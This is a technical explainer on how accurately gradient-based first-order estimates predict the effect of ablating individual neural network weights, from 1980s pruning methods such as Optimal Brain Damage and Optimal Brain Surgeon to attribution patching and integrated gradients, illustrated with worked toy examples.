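# How well gradients predict the effect of removing a neural network's weights

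## Removing a weight and estimating the effect from a gradient

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically, and nobody records what each one is for. One way to find out is ablation, in which a researcher sets a weight to zero, runs the network again and measures what changed. Large networks have billions of weights, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate the effect of removing each one, which gives them all the estimates at once. These estimates are useful only to the extent that they match the results of actual ablation. Engineers have used such estimates to shrink networks since the late 1980s. More recently, researchers have used them to look for the parts of language models that hold a piece of knowledge or support a behaviour.

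### What ablation measures and what it costs

Most weights belong to connections between units. A unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, to which many networks add a constant called a bias. The unit then applies a fixed function to z and passes on the result, called its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Running the network once from input to output is called a forward pass.

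The loss is a number that measures how bad the output is. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. An ablation study can use as its metric, L, either the loss or any other number computed from the output, such as the gap between the scores of two possible answers. The measured effect of ablating a weight is L with that weight set to zero, minus L with it at its trained value. All other weights stay the same.

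This definition goes back at least to *Optimal Brain Damage*, in which Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a parameter's "saliency" as the change in the training objective caused by deleting it. They deleted a parameter by setting it to zero and freezing it there. Their network recognized handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters. Even at that size, they thought it "prohibitively laborious" to delete each parameter in turn and re-evaluate the objective.

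*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) points out that measuring the effect of removing each weight in a network with M parameters takes M evaluations. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest model with public weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters. At a hundred runs a second, removing each weight in turn and testing the model on a single passage would take almost 900 years. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights would take two and a half years.

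### The first-order estimate

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the metric L, one per weight. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes when w changes slightly and the other weights stay fixed. One backward pass computes the whole list by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Including the initial forward pass, computing the derivatives for all the weights therefore takes roughly as much compute as three ablations.

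To get from a derivative to a prediction about removal, hold all the other weights fixed and treat L as a function of w alone. Removing the weight is a step of length −w, from its present value to zero. Taylor's theorem gives

L(0) = L(w) − w·L′(w) + ½·w²·L″(ξ),

where ξ is some number between 0 and w. Moving L(w) to the left-hand side leaves the measured effect there:

L(0) − L(w) = −w·L′(w) + ½·w²·L″(ξ).

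The first term on the right, the negative of the weight times the derivative, is the first-order estimate. The second term is the remainder, which the estimate leaves out. The remainder is zero when L is linear between the weight's current value and zero, and it grows with the square of the weight and with the curvature of L over that range.

The effect also equals exactly −w times the average slope of L over the interval from 0 to w. The estimate replaces that average with the slope at one end of the interval. The average-slope formula also holds for ReLU networks, whose slopes can jump and whose second derivative therefore does not exist everywhere.

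Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, applied the same derivation to the output of a whole unit instead of a weight. They dropped the remainder mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected ReLUs to keep the second-order term small. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) calls the first-order expansion the most common way to estimate how much a removal will change the loss.

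Throughout this report, the predicted change in L from removing a weight w is −w·∂L/∂w. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.2, removing it should raise L by 0.1. That rise means worse performance if L is a loss, but better performance if L is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses the same sign. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus, so a negative score there marks a weight whose removal should raise the loss.

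### Averaging over examples

One example rarely settles what a weight does, so researchers compute the estimate on many examples and combine the results. The method of combining matters a good deal. Take three weights and two examples, with L as the loss:

| | Estimate on example 1 | Estimate on example 2 | Signed average | Average absolute value | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
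| Weight B | +0.28 | +0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.078 |
| Weight C | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each column puts a different weight on top.

The signed average is the first-order estimate of how ablation will change the average loss, so it suits anyone asking whether a removal will make a behaviour more or less likely overall. Weight A scores zero because removing it should help one example as much as it hurts the other. The signed average also takes the least compute of the three. As Orgad and colleagues note, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so there is no need to score examples one by one.

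The average absolute value measures how far removal should move a typical example in either direction, and it ranks weight A first. Shapira and colleagues use the signed average for responses they want to suppress and the average absolute value for responses they want to leave undisturbed, since a shift in either direction would count as damage. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues gave a statistical reason for preferring absolute values. If a score is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, its signed average is zero and carries no information, but its average absolute value is about 0.8σ.

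Squaring favours weights that matter a lot on a few examples, such as weight C. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues show that when the metric is a log-likelihood, the average square is an entry of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter.

On a single example, the absolute value and the square rank weights identically, but the rankings can differ after averaging or adding. It therefore matters when the sign is removed. Training software normally returns a gradient already averaged over a batch of examples. Taking the absolute value of that gradient differs from averaging absolute values, because positive and negative examples have already cancelled within the batch. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, computed one such absolute score on batches of 256 for small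 images and 16 for large ones, then summed over batches. The two settings allow quite different amounts of cancellation. The same paper describes how several pruning methods are related. Skeletonization, from the late 1980s, used the signed product of weight and derivative, the later method SNIP used its absolute value, and Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues used its square.

### Groups of weights

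Researchers often want to remove a whole unit or layer. To first order, the effects of separate removals add up, so the estimate for ablating a group is the sum of its members' signed scores, the group total:

−(w₁·∂L/∂w₁ + w₂·∂L/∂w₂ + …).

Summing the absolute values or squares of the scores measures how much the metric L depends on the weights taken one at a time, without letting positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose three weights have signed scores of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The signed scores sum to 0, which predicts that removing all three weights together leaves L unchanged. Their absolute values sum to 0.8 and their squares to 0.26, but neither figure predicts the result of any ablation. The sum of absolute values is still useful as an upper bound on the size of the group total.

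Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues offer two scores for a unit: the square of the sum of its weights' estimated effects, and the sum of the squares of those effects. They can compute the first directly from the gradient of a gate, a multiplier fixed at 1 on the unit's output. Two papers can therefore report different quantities for the same unit under the name "first-order importance".

### Attribution patching

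Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, reached the same formula from a different experiment. In activation patching, they keep the weights fixed and replace an activation with the value it took on another prompt. In Nanda's example, John and Mary go to a store and one of them gives the other a bag. The next word should be "Mary" if John gives the bag and "John" if Mary does. Researchers copy an activation from one prompt's run into the other's and measure how the gap between the two names' scores changes. This shows whether that activation carries the information about who gave the bag.

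Patching activations one at a time takes even more computation, because an activation has a separate value at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion places to patch single neurons in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each patch by subtracting the old activation from the new one and multiplying the difference by the derivative of the metric with respect to that activation. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to do this for every activation in the network. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), Nanda calculates that this reduces the computation needed to score every head at each of 100 tokens by a factor of about 30,000.

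*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a variable t that moves an activation from its old value at t = 0 to its new value at t = 1. The exact effect is the difference in the metric between t = 0 and t = 1, and attribution patching estimates it with the slope at t = 0. Removing a weight can be written the same way, by multiplying the weight by 1 − t, and the slope at t = 0 is then −w·∂L/∂w. Kramár and colleagues also trace the expansion behind attribution patching partly to the pruning work of Molchanov and colleagues.

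The two estimates also meet in an exact identity. Take a unit without a bias, with pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. A small change in w₁ changes z by x₁ times as much, so ∂L/∂w₁ = x₁·∂L/∂z, and likewise for the other weights. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and adding gives

w₁·∂L/∂w₁ + w₂·∂L/∂w₂ + … = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)·∂L/∂z = z·∂L/∂z.

Tanaka and colleagues prove this as a step towards a larger result, treating a bias as one more weight whose input is always 1. Negating both sides gives the group total of the unit's incoming weights on the left and the attribution-patching estimate for replacing z with zero on the right. Removing the weights and replacing z also have the same effect, because a unit whose incoming weights are all zero has a pre-activation of zero. If the unit keeps a bias b, z becomes b instead, and the estimate becomes −(z − b)·∂L/∂z.

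Scores for weights and activations still have to be read differently, because a language model applies the same weights at every token position. The derivative for a weight adds up contributions from all the positions, and the group total above becomes a sum of −z·∂L/∂z over them. Ablating a weight removes it at every position, whereas a patch can change an activation at the word "John" alone. Le Cun and colleagues' digit reader also reused weights, with 2,578 parameters controlling about 100,000 connections.

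Patching and ablation also use different reference values. Patching compares an activation with its value on a chosen second prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of anything the two prompts share. In the bag example, Nanda learns nothing about how the model recognizes that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Ablation compares a weight with zero, so it removes everything the weight contributes, including general grammar. Orgad and colleagues point out that ablation doesn't require choosing a token position or a second prompt. Zero is a convention, and the formula also works with other reference values. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swap weights between a base model and a version with further training, and estimate the effect as the difference between the two weights times the derivative.

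Attribution scores are simpler to add for weights than for activations. Nanda warns that activation scores add up within a layer but not across layers, because patching an early activation also changes the later ones. Setting a weight in layer 7 to zero doesn't change the weights in layer 8, so the summed scores of any set of weights, even across layers, are a proper first-order estimate of the effect of removing them all.

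### Size, ranking and joint removal

It is still unsettled how well the linear step works, even for activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a 2025 review that lists this as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the step can be judged in several ways. The most demanding test is whether it predicts the size of the effect, for example whether removing a weight with an estimate of +0.1 raises the loss by about 0.1.

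Many uses need only the ranking of the estimates, not their sizes. If every estimate were half the measured effect, the sizes would be wrong but the ranking would be perfect, with a rank correlation of 1. *Model-Dowser* (2026), on keeping image-and-text models from forgetting old skills during new training, presents its first-order weight score as a way to rank parameters, not to predict the exact shift. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that shrinking every weight by one per cent instead of removing it would give the same first-order ranking, since all the scores shrink in proportion. Kramár and colleagues use the ranking as a filter, running the real patch on the highest-scoring components first. Nanda argues that a filter should avoid missing important components more than flagging unimportant ones, because the real patch reveals a false alarm but is never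 run on components ranked near the bottom.

Gradient estimates that are accurate for single weights can still be wrong when summed to predict the effect of removing a group. Shapira and colleagues write out the second-order terms that this sum omits, which are a curvature term for each weight and an interaction term for each pair, both taken from the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Measuring every joint effect is impractical because testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution*, and that is more than a quadrillion for n = 50. Researchers therefore measure joint effects only for the groups they choose, and they often choose by gradient. Shapira and colleagues, for example, used their scores to pick 1,000 weights from each of two language models, set them all to zero at once, and took their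 results from the modified models.

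## Small examples in which the estimate can be checked by hand

With only one or two weights, we can calculate both the first-order estimate and the measured effect by hand, and easily find the reason for any difference between them. In the five examples below, the metric L is the function's output, so a negative effect means that ablation lowers the output. Some of the examples come from research on scoring a network's inputs instead of its weights. The same arithmetic applies to both. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes that multiplying an input by its gradient gives a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting that input to zero.

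### A linear output

The function L = 2w₁ + 5w₂ equals 1 when w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and its derivatives are 2 and 5. The estimate for w₁ is −3 × 2 = −6, and removing w₁ takes L from 1 to −5. The estimate for w₂ is +5, and removing w₂ takes L from 1 to 6. The estimate for removing both weights is the sum, −1, and removing both takes L from 1 to 0. Every estimate is exact because the slope for each weight stays constant as that weight goes to zero and doesn't depend on the other weight.

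Parts of real networks come close to this. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities, and set each of their 4,096 subsets to zero in turn. The sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 99% of the variation in the joint effects and was not systematically too high or too low. This shows that effects inside a language model can add, but it does not test whether gradients would have predicted them, because Yavuz summed measured effects. The experiment also changed activations at one token rather than weights.

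### Saturation

The sigmoid function, L = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its value is 0.9997 at w = 8 and 0.5 at w = 0, so the measured effect of removing the weight is −0.4997. Its derivative, L(1 − L), is 0.000335 at w = 8. Multiplying this by the change in w, −8, gives an estimate of −0.0027, which is too small by a factor of about 186.

The same calculation for smaller weights shows how the gap opens up:

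| w | Estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.197 | −0.231 |
| 2 | −0.210 | −0.381 |
| 4 | −0.071 | −0.482 |
| 8 | −0.0027 | −0.4997 |

The estimate gets the ranking of the weights wrong, as well as the size of their effects. The measured effect keeps growing with w, but the estimate peaks near w = 1.5 and then shrinks. As a result, the estimate ranks the most important weight in the table last, and a filter based on the estimate would miss that weight.

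Adding the second-order term hardly helps. The curvature at w = 8 is almost as close to zero as the slope, so the corrected estimate is only −0.013, still 37 times too small. Nearly all of the drop happens between w = 4 and w = 0, and the derivatives at w = 8 contain very little information about that range.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as a flattening of the model's output around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an extreme example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 1. Attention in language models can saturate in a similar way. A gradient can also vanish because training has brought the loss to a minimum.

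### Products and over-counting

Now let L = u × v, with u = 2 and v = 3, so that L = 6. The derivative with respect to u is 3, so the estimated change in L from removing u is −2 × 3 = −6. For v, it is −3 × 2 = −6. Both estimates are exact, since removing either weight takes L from 6 to 0. But they sum to −12, while removing both weights lowers L by only 6.

Removing u already makes the product uv zero, so removing v as well changes nothing. Removing either weight alone lowers the output by the same 6 units, and the sum counts them twice. The first-order sum leaves out the interaction term, which is the second derivative with respect to u and v multiplied by the two steps, or 1 × (−2) × (−3) = +6. Adding it gives −12 + 6 = −6, so the second-order correction is exact here, although it barely helped for the sigmoid.

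Over-counting gets worse with depth. If L is the product of k weights, the estimate for removing any one of them is −L, so the estimates add up to k times the measured effect of removing them all. Networks multiply weights along every path from input to output, but a real output sums over many such paths, and the functions between layers complicate the count. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the general pattern as an AND gate, in which one component works only if two others both work, so breaking either of the two has the full effect.

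Yavuz also found milder over-counting in language models, using questions that need two facts in a row, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with the values they took when the model was answering only the first half of the question, which often made it answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, overwriting a subset of the neurons together had, on average, about 80% of the summed effects of overwriting each one alone. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly enough to stand out, so the shortfall presumably comes from many small interactions. Gradient error can't explain it, because the single-neuron effects were measured, not estimated from gradients.

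### Redundant weights

The fourth function is L = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. The sum a + b is 2, well above the cap, so L = 1 and small changes in either weight don't change it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both estimates. Removing either weight alone leaves L = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so each estimate is exactly right. Removing both weights changes L by −1, from 1 to 0, but the two estimates add up to a predicted change of 0.

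Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this kind, with two inputs in place of the weights, to show that both gradients and one-at-a-time perturbation can overlook inputs that matter. The error comes from scoring weights one at a time, so someone with unlimited computing time who ablated every weight separately instead of using gradients would still conclude that a and b do nothing.

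*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy, where this problem first came up. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter.

When the weights are only partly redundant, the gradient estimate and exact ablation give different results. With a = b = 0.8, the sum is 1.6, which is still above the cap, so both gradients are still zero. But removing one weight leaves 0.8, a measured effect of −0.2. Removing both has an effect of −1. The exact single ablations add up to −0.4, which reflects some of that joint effect, whereas the gradient estimates add up to 0.

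One remedy is to remove weights one at a time and rescore the rest after each removal. Once a is removed, the sum is 0.8, which is below the cap, so the slope for b is 1 and its new estimate is −0.8, which is exact. Rescoring takes more computation, and the order of removal determines which weight appears important. Shapira and colleagues computed all their scores on the original model, and they warn that a ranking made this way can miss weights whose importance appears only in combination.

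Another remedy is to start with both weights at zero, where L = 0, and restore them. Restoring either one raises L to that weight's value. The slope at zero is 1, so even the gradient predicts this correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an OR gate, since A or B alone is enough, and they show that restoring parts finds both A and B while breaking parts finds neither. The product has the opposite problem, because restoring only one of u and v when both are zero has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore run both kinds of experiment and compare the results to distinguish AND gates, OR gates and plain sums. By their analysis, a gradient estimate of removal finds no part of an OR gate, while a search that actually removes connections one after another finds some of it.

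It is less clear how often trained networks contain such pairs. Mueller argues that redundancy must be common, because engineers can prune networks heavily without losing much performance. He also says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated several components of a large language model causing the same effect at the same time. The evidence was better for backups, which are components that do little until another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%. An effect of that size is still usually enough to notice.

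### A unit that is switched off

The last function is a ReLU unit with two inputs, both equal to 1, and weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3. Its pre-activation is 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit is off and L = 0. A small change in either weight leaves it off, so both gradients and both estimates are zero.

The estimate of 0 is correct for w₁, because removing w₁ makes the pre-activation −3 and the unit stays off. Removing w₂ makes the pre-activation 2, which switches the unit on, so the measured effect is +2 rather than the estimated 0. The negative weight w₂ was keeping the unit off, but no derivative at the current value reflects this. The second derivative is also zero, so a second-order correction would not change the estimate.

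Just past the point where a ReLU unit switches on, the estimate is too large instead of too small. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit with a bias of −10. If its input is 10.1, the output is 0.1, and removing the input lowers the output by 0.1. But the slope is 1, so the estimated drop is 10.1, about a hundred times too large. If the input is 9.9, the unit is off and the estimate is 0. Raising the input from 9.9 to 10.1 therefore changes the estimate by more than 10, but changes the measured effect by only 0.1.

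The examples with two weights can be set side by side, with the sum of the exact single ablations between the estimate and the joint effect:

| Function | Group total (sum of estimates) | Sum of measured single effects | Measured joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ + 5w₂, with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| u × v, with u = 2, v = 3 | −12 | −12 | −6 |
| min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
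| min(1, a + b), with a = b = 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| ReLU(w₁ + w₂), with w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers differ by the gradient's error, and the last two differ by the interaction between the weights. The interaction would remain even if the effect of removing each weight individually were measured exactly. In the product and the fully redundant pair, all of the error comes from interaction. In the ReLU unit, the gradient's error and the interaction cancel, so the group total is right even though one of the estimates in it is badly wrong. A good match on a group's total is therefore weak evidence that the scores within the group are accurate.

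### Averaging the gradient along the way to zero

The first-order estimate is inaccurate because it uses the slope at the weight's current value instead of the average slope between that value and zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for a network's inputs, estimates the average by sampling the slope at many points over that range.

For the sigmoid with w = 8, four samples give a close estimate. The slopes at w = 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 0.1966, 0.0452, 0.0066 and 0.0009. Their average is 0.0623, and multiplying by −8 gives −0.4987, against a measured effect of −0.4997. Most of the estimate comes from the sample at w = 1, where the curve is steep. For the ReLU unit, as w₂ moves from −3 to 0, the unit is off for the first third and on, with a slope of 1, for the rest. The average slope is therefore 2/3, and the estimate of −(−3) × 2/3 = +2 is exact.

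For a group, the standard version shrinks all the weights together in a straight line. It multiplies each by a factor α that runs between 0 and 1, and gives weight wᵢ the share

−wᵢ × (average of ∂L/∂wᵢ over all values of α).

The shares add up exactly to the measured effect of removing the whole group. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It requires the output to change continuously as the weights go to zero, which can fail where a normalization layer makes the output independent of the weights' overall scale. The average also has to count every part of the path equally. Otherwise, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out, the shares generally don't add up to the exact total.

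For the product uv, integrated gradients use the straight path u = 2α, v = 3α. The slope for u is v, which averages 1.5 along the path, so u gets −2 × 1.5 = −3. v also gets −3, and the total of −6 equals the effect of removing both weights. For min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, the slope for each weight is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. Each weight therefore gets −½, and the total is −1, again the effect of removing both. Single ablations give each of these weights a score of 0, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1.

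### How the path divides the total

The straight line is only one way to reach zero. Someone could remove u completely and then v, or v and then u, and each route divides the total differently. The table compares the product with another function from Sundararajan and colleagues, min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, whose value is 1:

| Route to zero | u in u × v | v in u × v | a in min(a, b) | b in min(a, b) |
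|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together, in a straight line | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| u (or a) first | −6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| v (or b) first | 0 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the two orders | −3 | −3 | −½ | −½ |

Every route gives the right total, −6 for the product and −1 for the minimum, but the shares range from all of the total to none of it. On the straight path, a is always the smaller weight, so it gets all the credit for min(a, b), although removing b alone would also take the output to zero. Averaging over all orders, known in economics as the Shapley value, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these answers "seems somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal shares to two variables with identical roles and equal values.

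A weight's share also does not predict the effect of removing that weight alone. In the redundant pair, each weight has a share of −½, but removing either one changes nothing. To give the exact effect of a single ablation, the path must change only that weight, so every weight needs its own path. There is no reason to do this, because one run with the weight set to zero gives the same answer without approximation.

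### What the extra passes cost

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually brought the sum of the shares to within 5% of its exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with the actual difference in output, and adding steps if the two disagree. Three hundred gradients take about as much compute as 900 forward passes, or nine seconds at 100 passes a second. At that rate, single ablations of every weight in a model with 8 billion weights would take two and a half years. Averaging over removal orders takes far longer, because a single order already needs one run per variable and n variables have n! orders.

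Adding up gradients along the straight path can improve a ranking of weights, even when exact effects aren't needed. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) gradually shrank the weights of individual neurons in ResNet-56, an image classifier, and measured the size of the gradient along the way. For several neurons, the gradient started low and rose steeply as the weights approached zero, as it does on the sigmoid. The paper then compared pruning the network using the gradient at the starting point with pruning it using gradients added up along the path, in both cases multiplied by the size of the weights. The unpruned network classified 93.5% of images correctly. With 85% of its parameters removed and no retraining, accuracy was 90.3% using the starting-point score and 92.8% using the path score. With 90% removed, accuracy was 10% using the starting-point score, no better than guessing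 among ten classes, and 85.4% using the path score.

Yvinec and colleagues added up the sizes of the gradients without their signs, so increases and decreases along the path couldn't cancel. Their score therefore doesn't equal the effect of any ablation, but it does improve the ranking. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest integrated gradients as a possible fix for their own scores, which estimate the importance of parts of a network's parameters but become unreliable where gradients are small.

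## Trained networks near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient vanishes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, and it stops making progress where every derivative of that loss is zero. At such a minimum, the signed first-order estimate, −w·∂L/∂w, is zero for every weight. Its sum over all the weights is therefore also zero, which predicts that deleting the whole network would not change the loss. The engineers who first estimated the effects of removal, between 1988 and 1993, met this problem immediately because they wanted to shrink networks they had just trained.

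For example, a network with one weight might have the loss L = (w − c)², which training minimises by bringing w to c. The derivative, 2(w − c), is then zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weight is also zero. Removing it actually raises the loss from 0 to c². The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × c² × 2 = c², which equals the actual increase. The loss usually curves upwards on both sides of a minimum, and the second derivative measures how sharply, whereas on the saturated sigmoid it was almost as uninformative as the slope.

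The gradient vanishes only for the loss and the data used in training. The gradients of other metrics, such as the loss on new text or the difference between two answers' scores, are generally not zero, because the trained network is not at a minimum of those metrics.

### An error measure that keeps its slope

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky scored whole units by placing a gate on each unit's output. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, and estimated this as minus the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. The derivative fluctuated a good deal during training, so they used a running average, with a weight of 0.8 on the previous average and 0.2 on the new derivative.

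Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks to reduce the squared error, (t − o)², where t is the target and o is the output. The slope of this error with respect to the output is −2(t − o), which shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. Backpropagation multiplies every other derivative by this slope, so relevance scores computed from the squared error shrink too. Mozer and Smolensky therefore computed relevance from the absolute error, |t − o|, whose slope is 1 or −1 however small the error is.

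They compared absolute and squared error on a network with four inputs, A to D, whose output should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and another learned the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Over 100 training runs, the absolute error gave average scores of 1.49 to the rule unit and 0.17 to the exception unit. The squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and dominated the squared-error scores.

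Mozer and Smolensky also compared the estimated and measured effects of removing each input from a network that needed only one of its four inputs. Removing that input had a measured effect of 5.36, and removing any of the others had almost none. The estimates were within 0.03 of zero for the other three inputs and 0.46 for the needed one, which was enough to identify it but less than a tenth of the measured effect.

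### Curvature and Optimal Brain Damage

The other way out is to keep the training loss and use its second derivatives. For a set of weights removed together, the expansion to second order is

effect ≈ −Σ wᵢgᵢ + ½ Σ wᵢ²hᵢᵢ + Σ wᵢwⱼhᵢⱼ,

where gᵢ is the derivative for weight i, hᵢⱼ is an entry of the Hessian, and the last sum takes each pair of weights once. The first sum is the group total. The second contains the curvature along each weight separately, and the third contains the interactions.

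For example, the loss L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.1(w₁ − w₂)² has its minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where both derivatives are zero. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are 2.2 and the off-diagonal entries are 1.8. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by ½ × 2.2 = 1.1, and removing both raises it by 1.1 + 1.1 + 1.8 = 4. These second-order predictions are exact because the loss is quadratic.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla could not use the full expansion in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), because the Hessian of their digit reader had about 6.5 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions to simplify it:

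- Training has converged, so the first sum is zero.
- The effects of separate deletions add up, so the third sum is negligible.
- The loss is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms are negligible too.

That leaves a saliency of ½hᵢᵢwᵢ² for each weight. At a minimum no hᵢᵢ is negative, so the formula never predicts that a deletion will lower the loss. Computing all the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing the gradient. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to choose which weights to change when an image classifier has to forget a class.

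Le Cun and colleagues then deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the measured rise in the loss with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well for roughly the first 800 of the 2,578 parameters (about 30%). After that, the measured loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the number of interactions growing faster than the number of deleted weights, and to the later deletions involving larger weights, for which the higher-order terms matter more. The agreement is good for a formula that omits so much, but it covers only the weights that the formula ranked lowest, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts the effect of removing an important weight.

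Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency first did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights first. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before, even after losing 1,500 parameters.

The measured effect also depended on the metric. In an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, large groups of parameters appeared expendable based on their saliencies, and Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

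### Interactions and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Three years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, challenged the second assumption, that the Hessian's off-diagonal entries can be ignored. In every problem they had studied, many of the off-diagonal entries were as large as the diagonal ones. The effect of these entries depends on which weights are removed. In the quadratic approximation at a minimum, removing n weights together can raise the loss by anything from zero, if their effects cancel, to n times the sum of their saliencies, if they reinforce each other. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) is an attempt to choose weights whose effects cancel.

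Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight at a time and adjusts all the others to make up for it. Let δ be the list of changes to the weights and H the Hessian. The task is to make ½δᵀHδ as small as possible while the change to the deleted weight, number q, is exactly −w_q. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ + λe_q = 0, where e_q is 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. So δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, and the condition fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq. The result is an adjustment and a predicted rise in the loss:

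δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q, rise = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq and the rise equals Le Cun and colleagues' saliency. In the two-weight example above, the method removes w₁ and moves w₂ from 1 to 1.82, so the loss rises by 0.36 instead of 1.1.

The lower figure applies to a different operation from ablation, which leaves the other weights unchanged. For ablating a single weight at a minimum, ½h_qq·w_q² is the complete second-order prediction. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries matter when removing several weights at once or when the rest of the network can adapt.

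Hassibi and Stork compared three ways of choosing a weight to delete, using a nine-weight network trained to zero error on XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Deleting the smallest weight removed one leading into the output unit. Le Cun and colleagues' saliency selected a weight leading into a hidden unit, and Optimal Brain Surgeon selected a different weight leading into the same layer. After Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusted the remaining weights, its network still computed XOR perfectly. The other two networks could not return to zero error even with retraining. In repeated experiments from other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes selected the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

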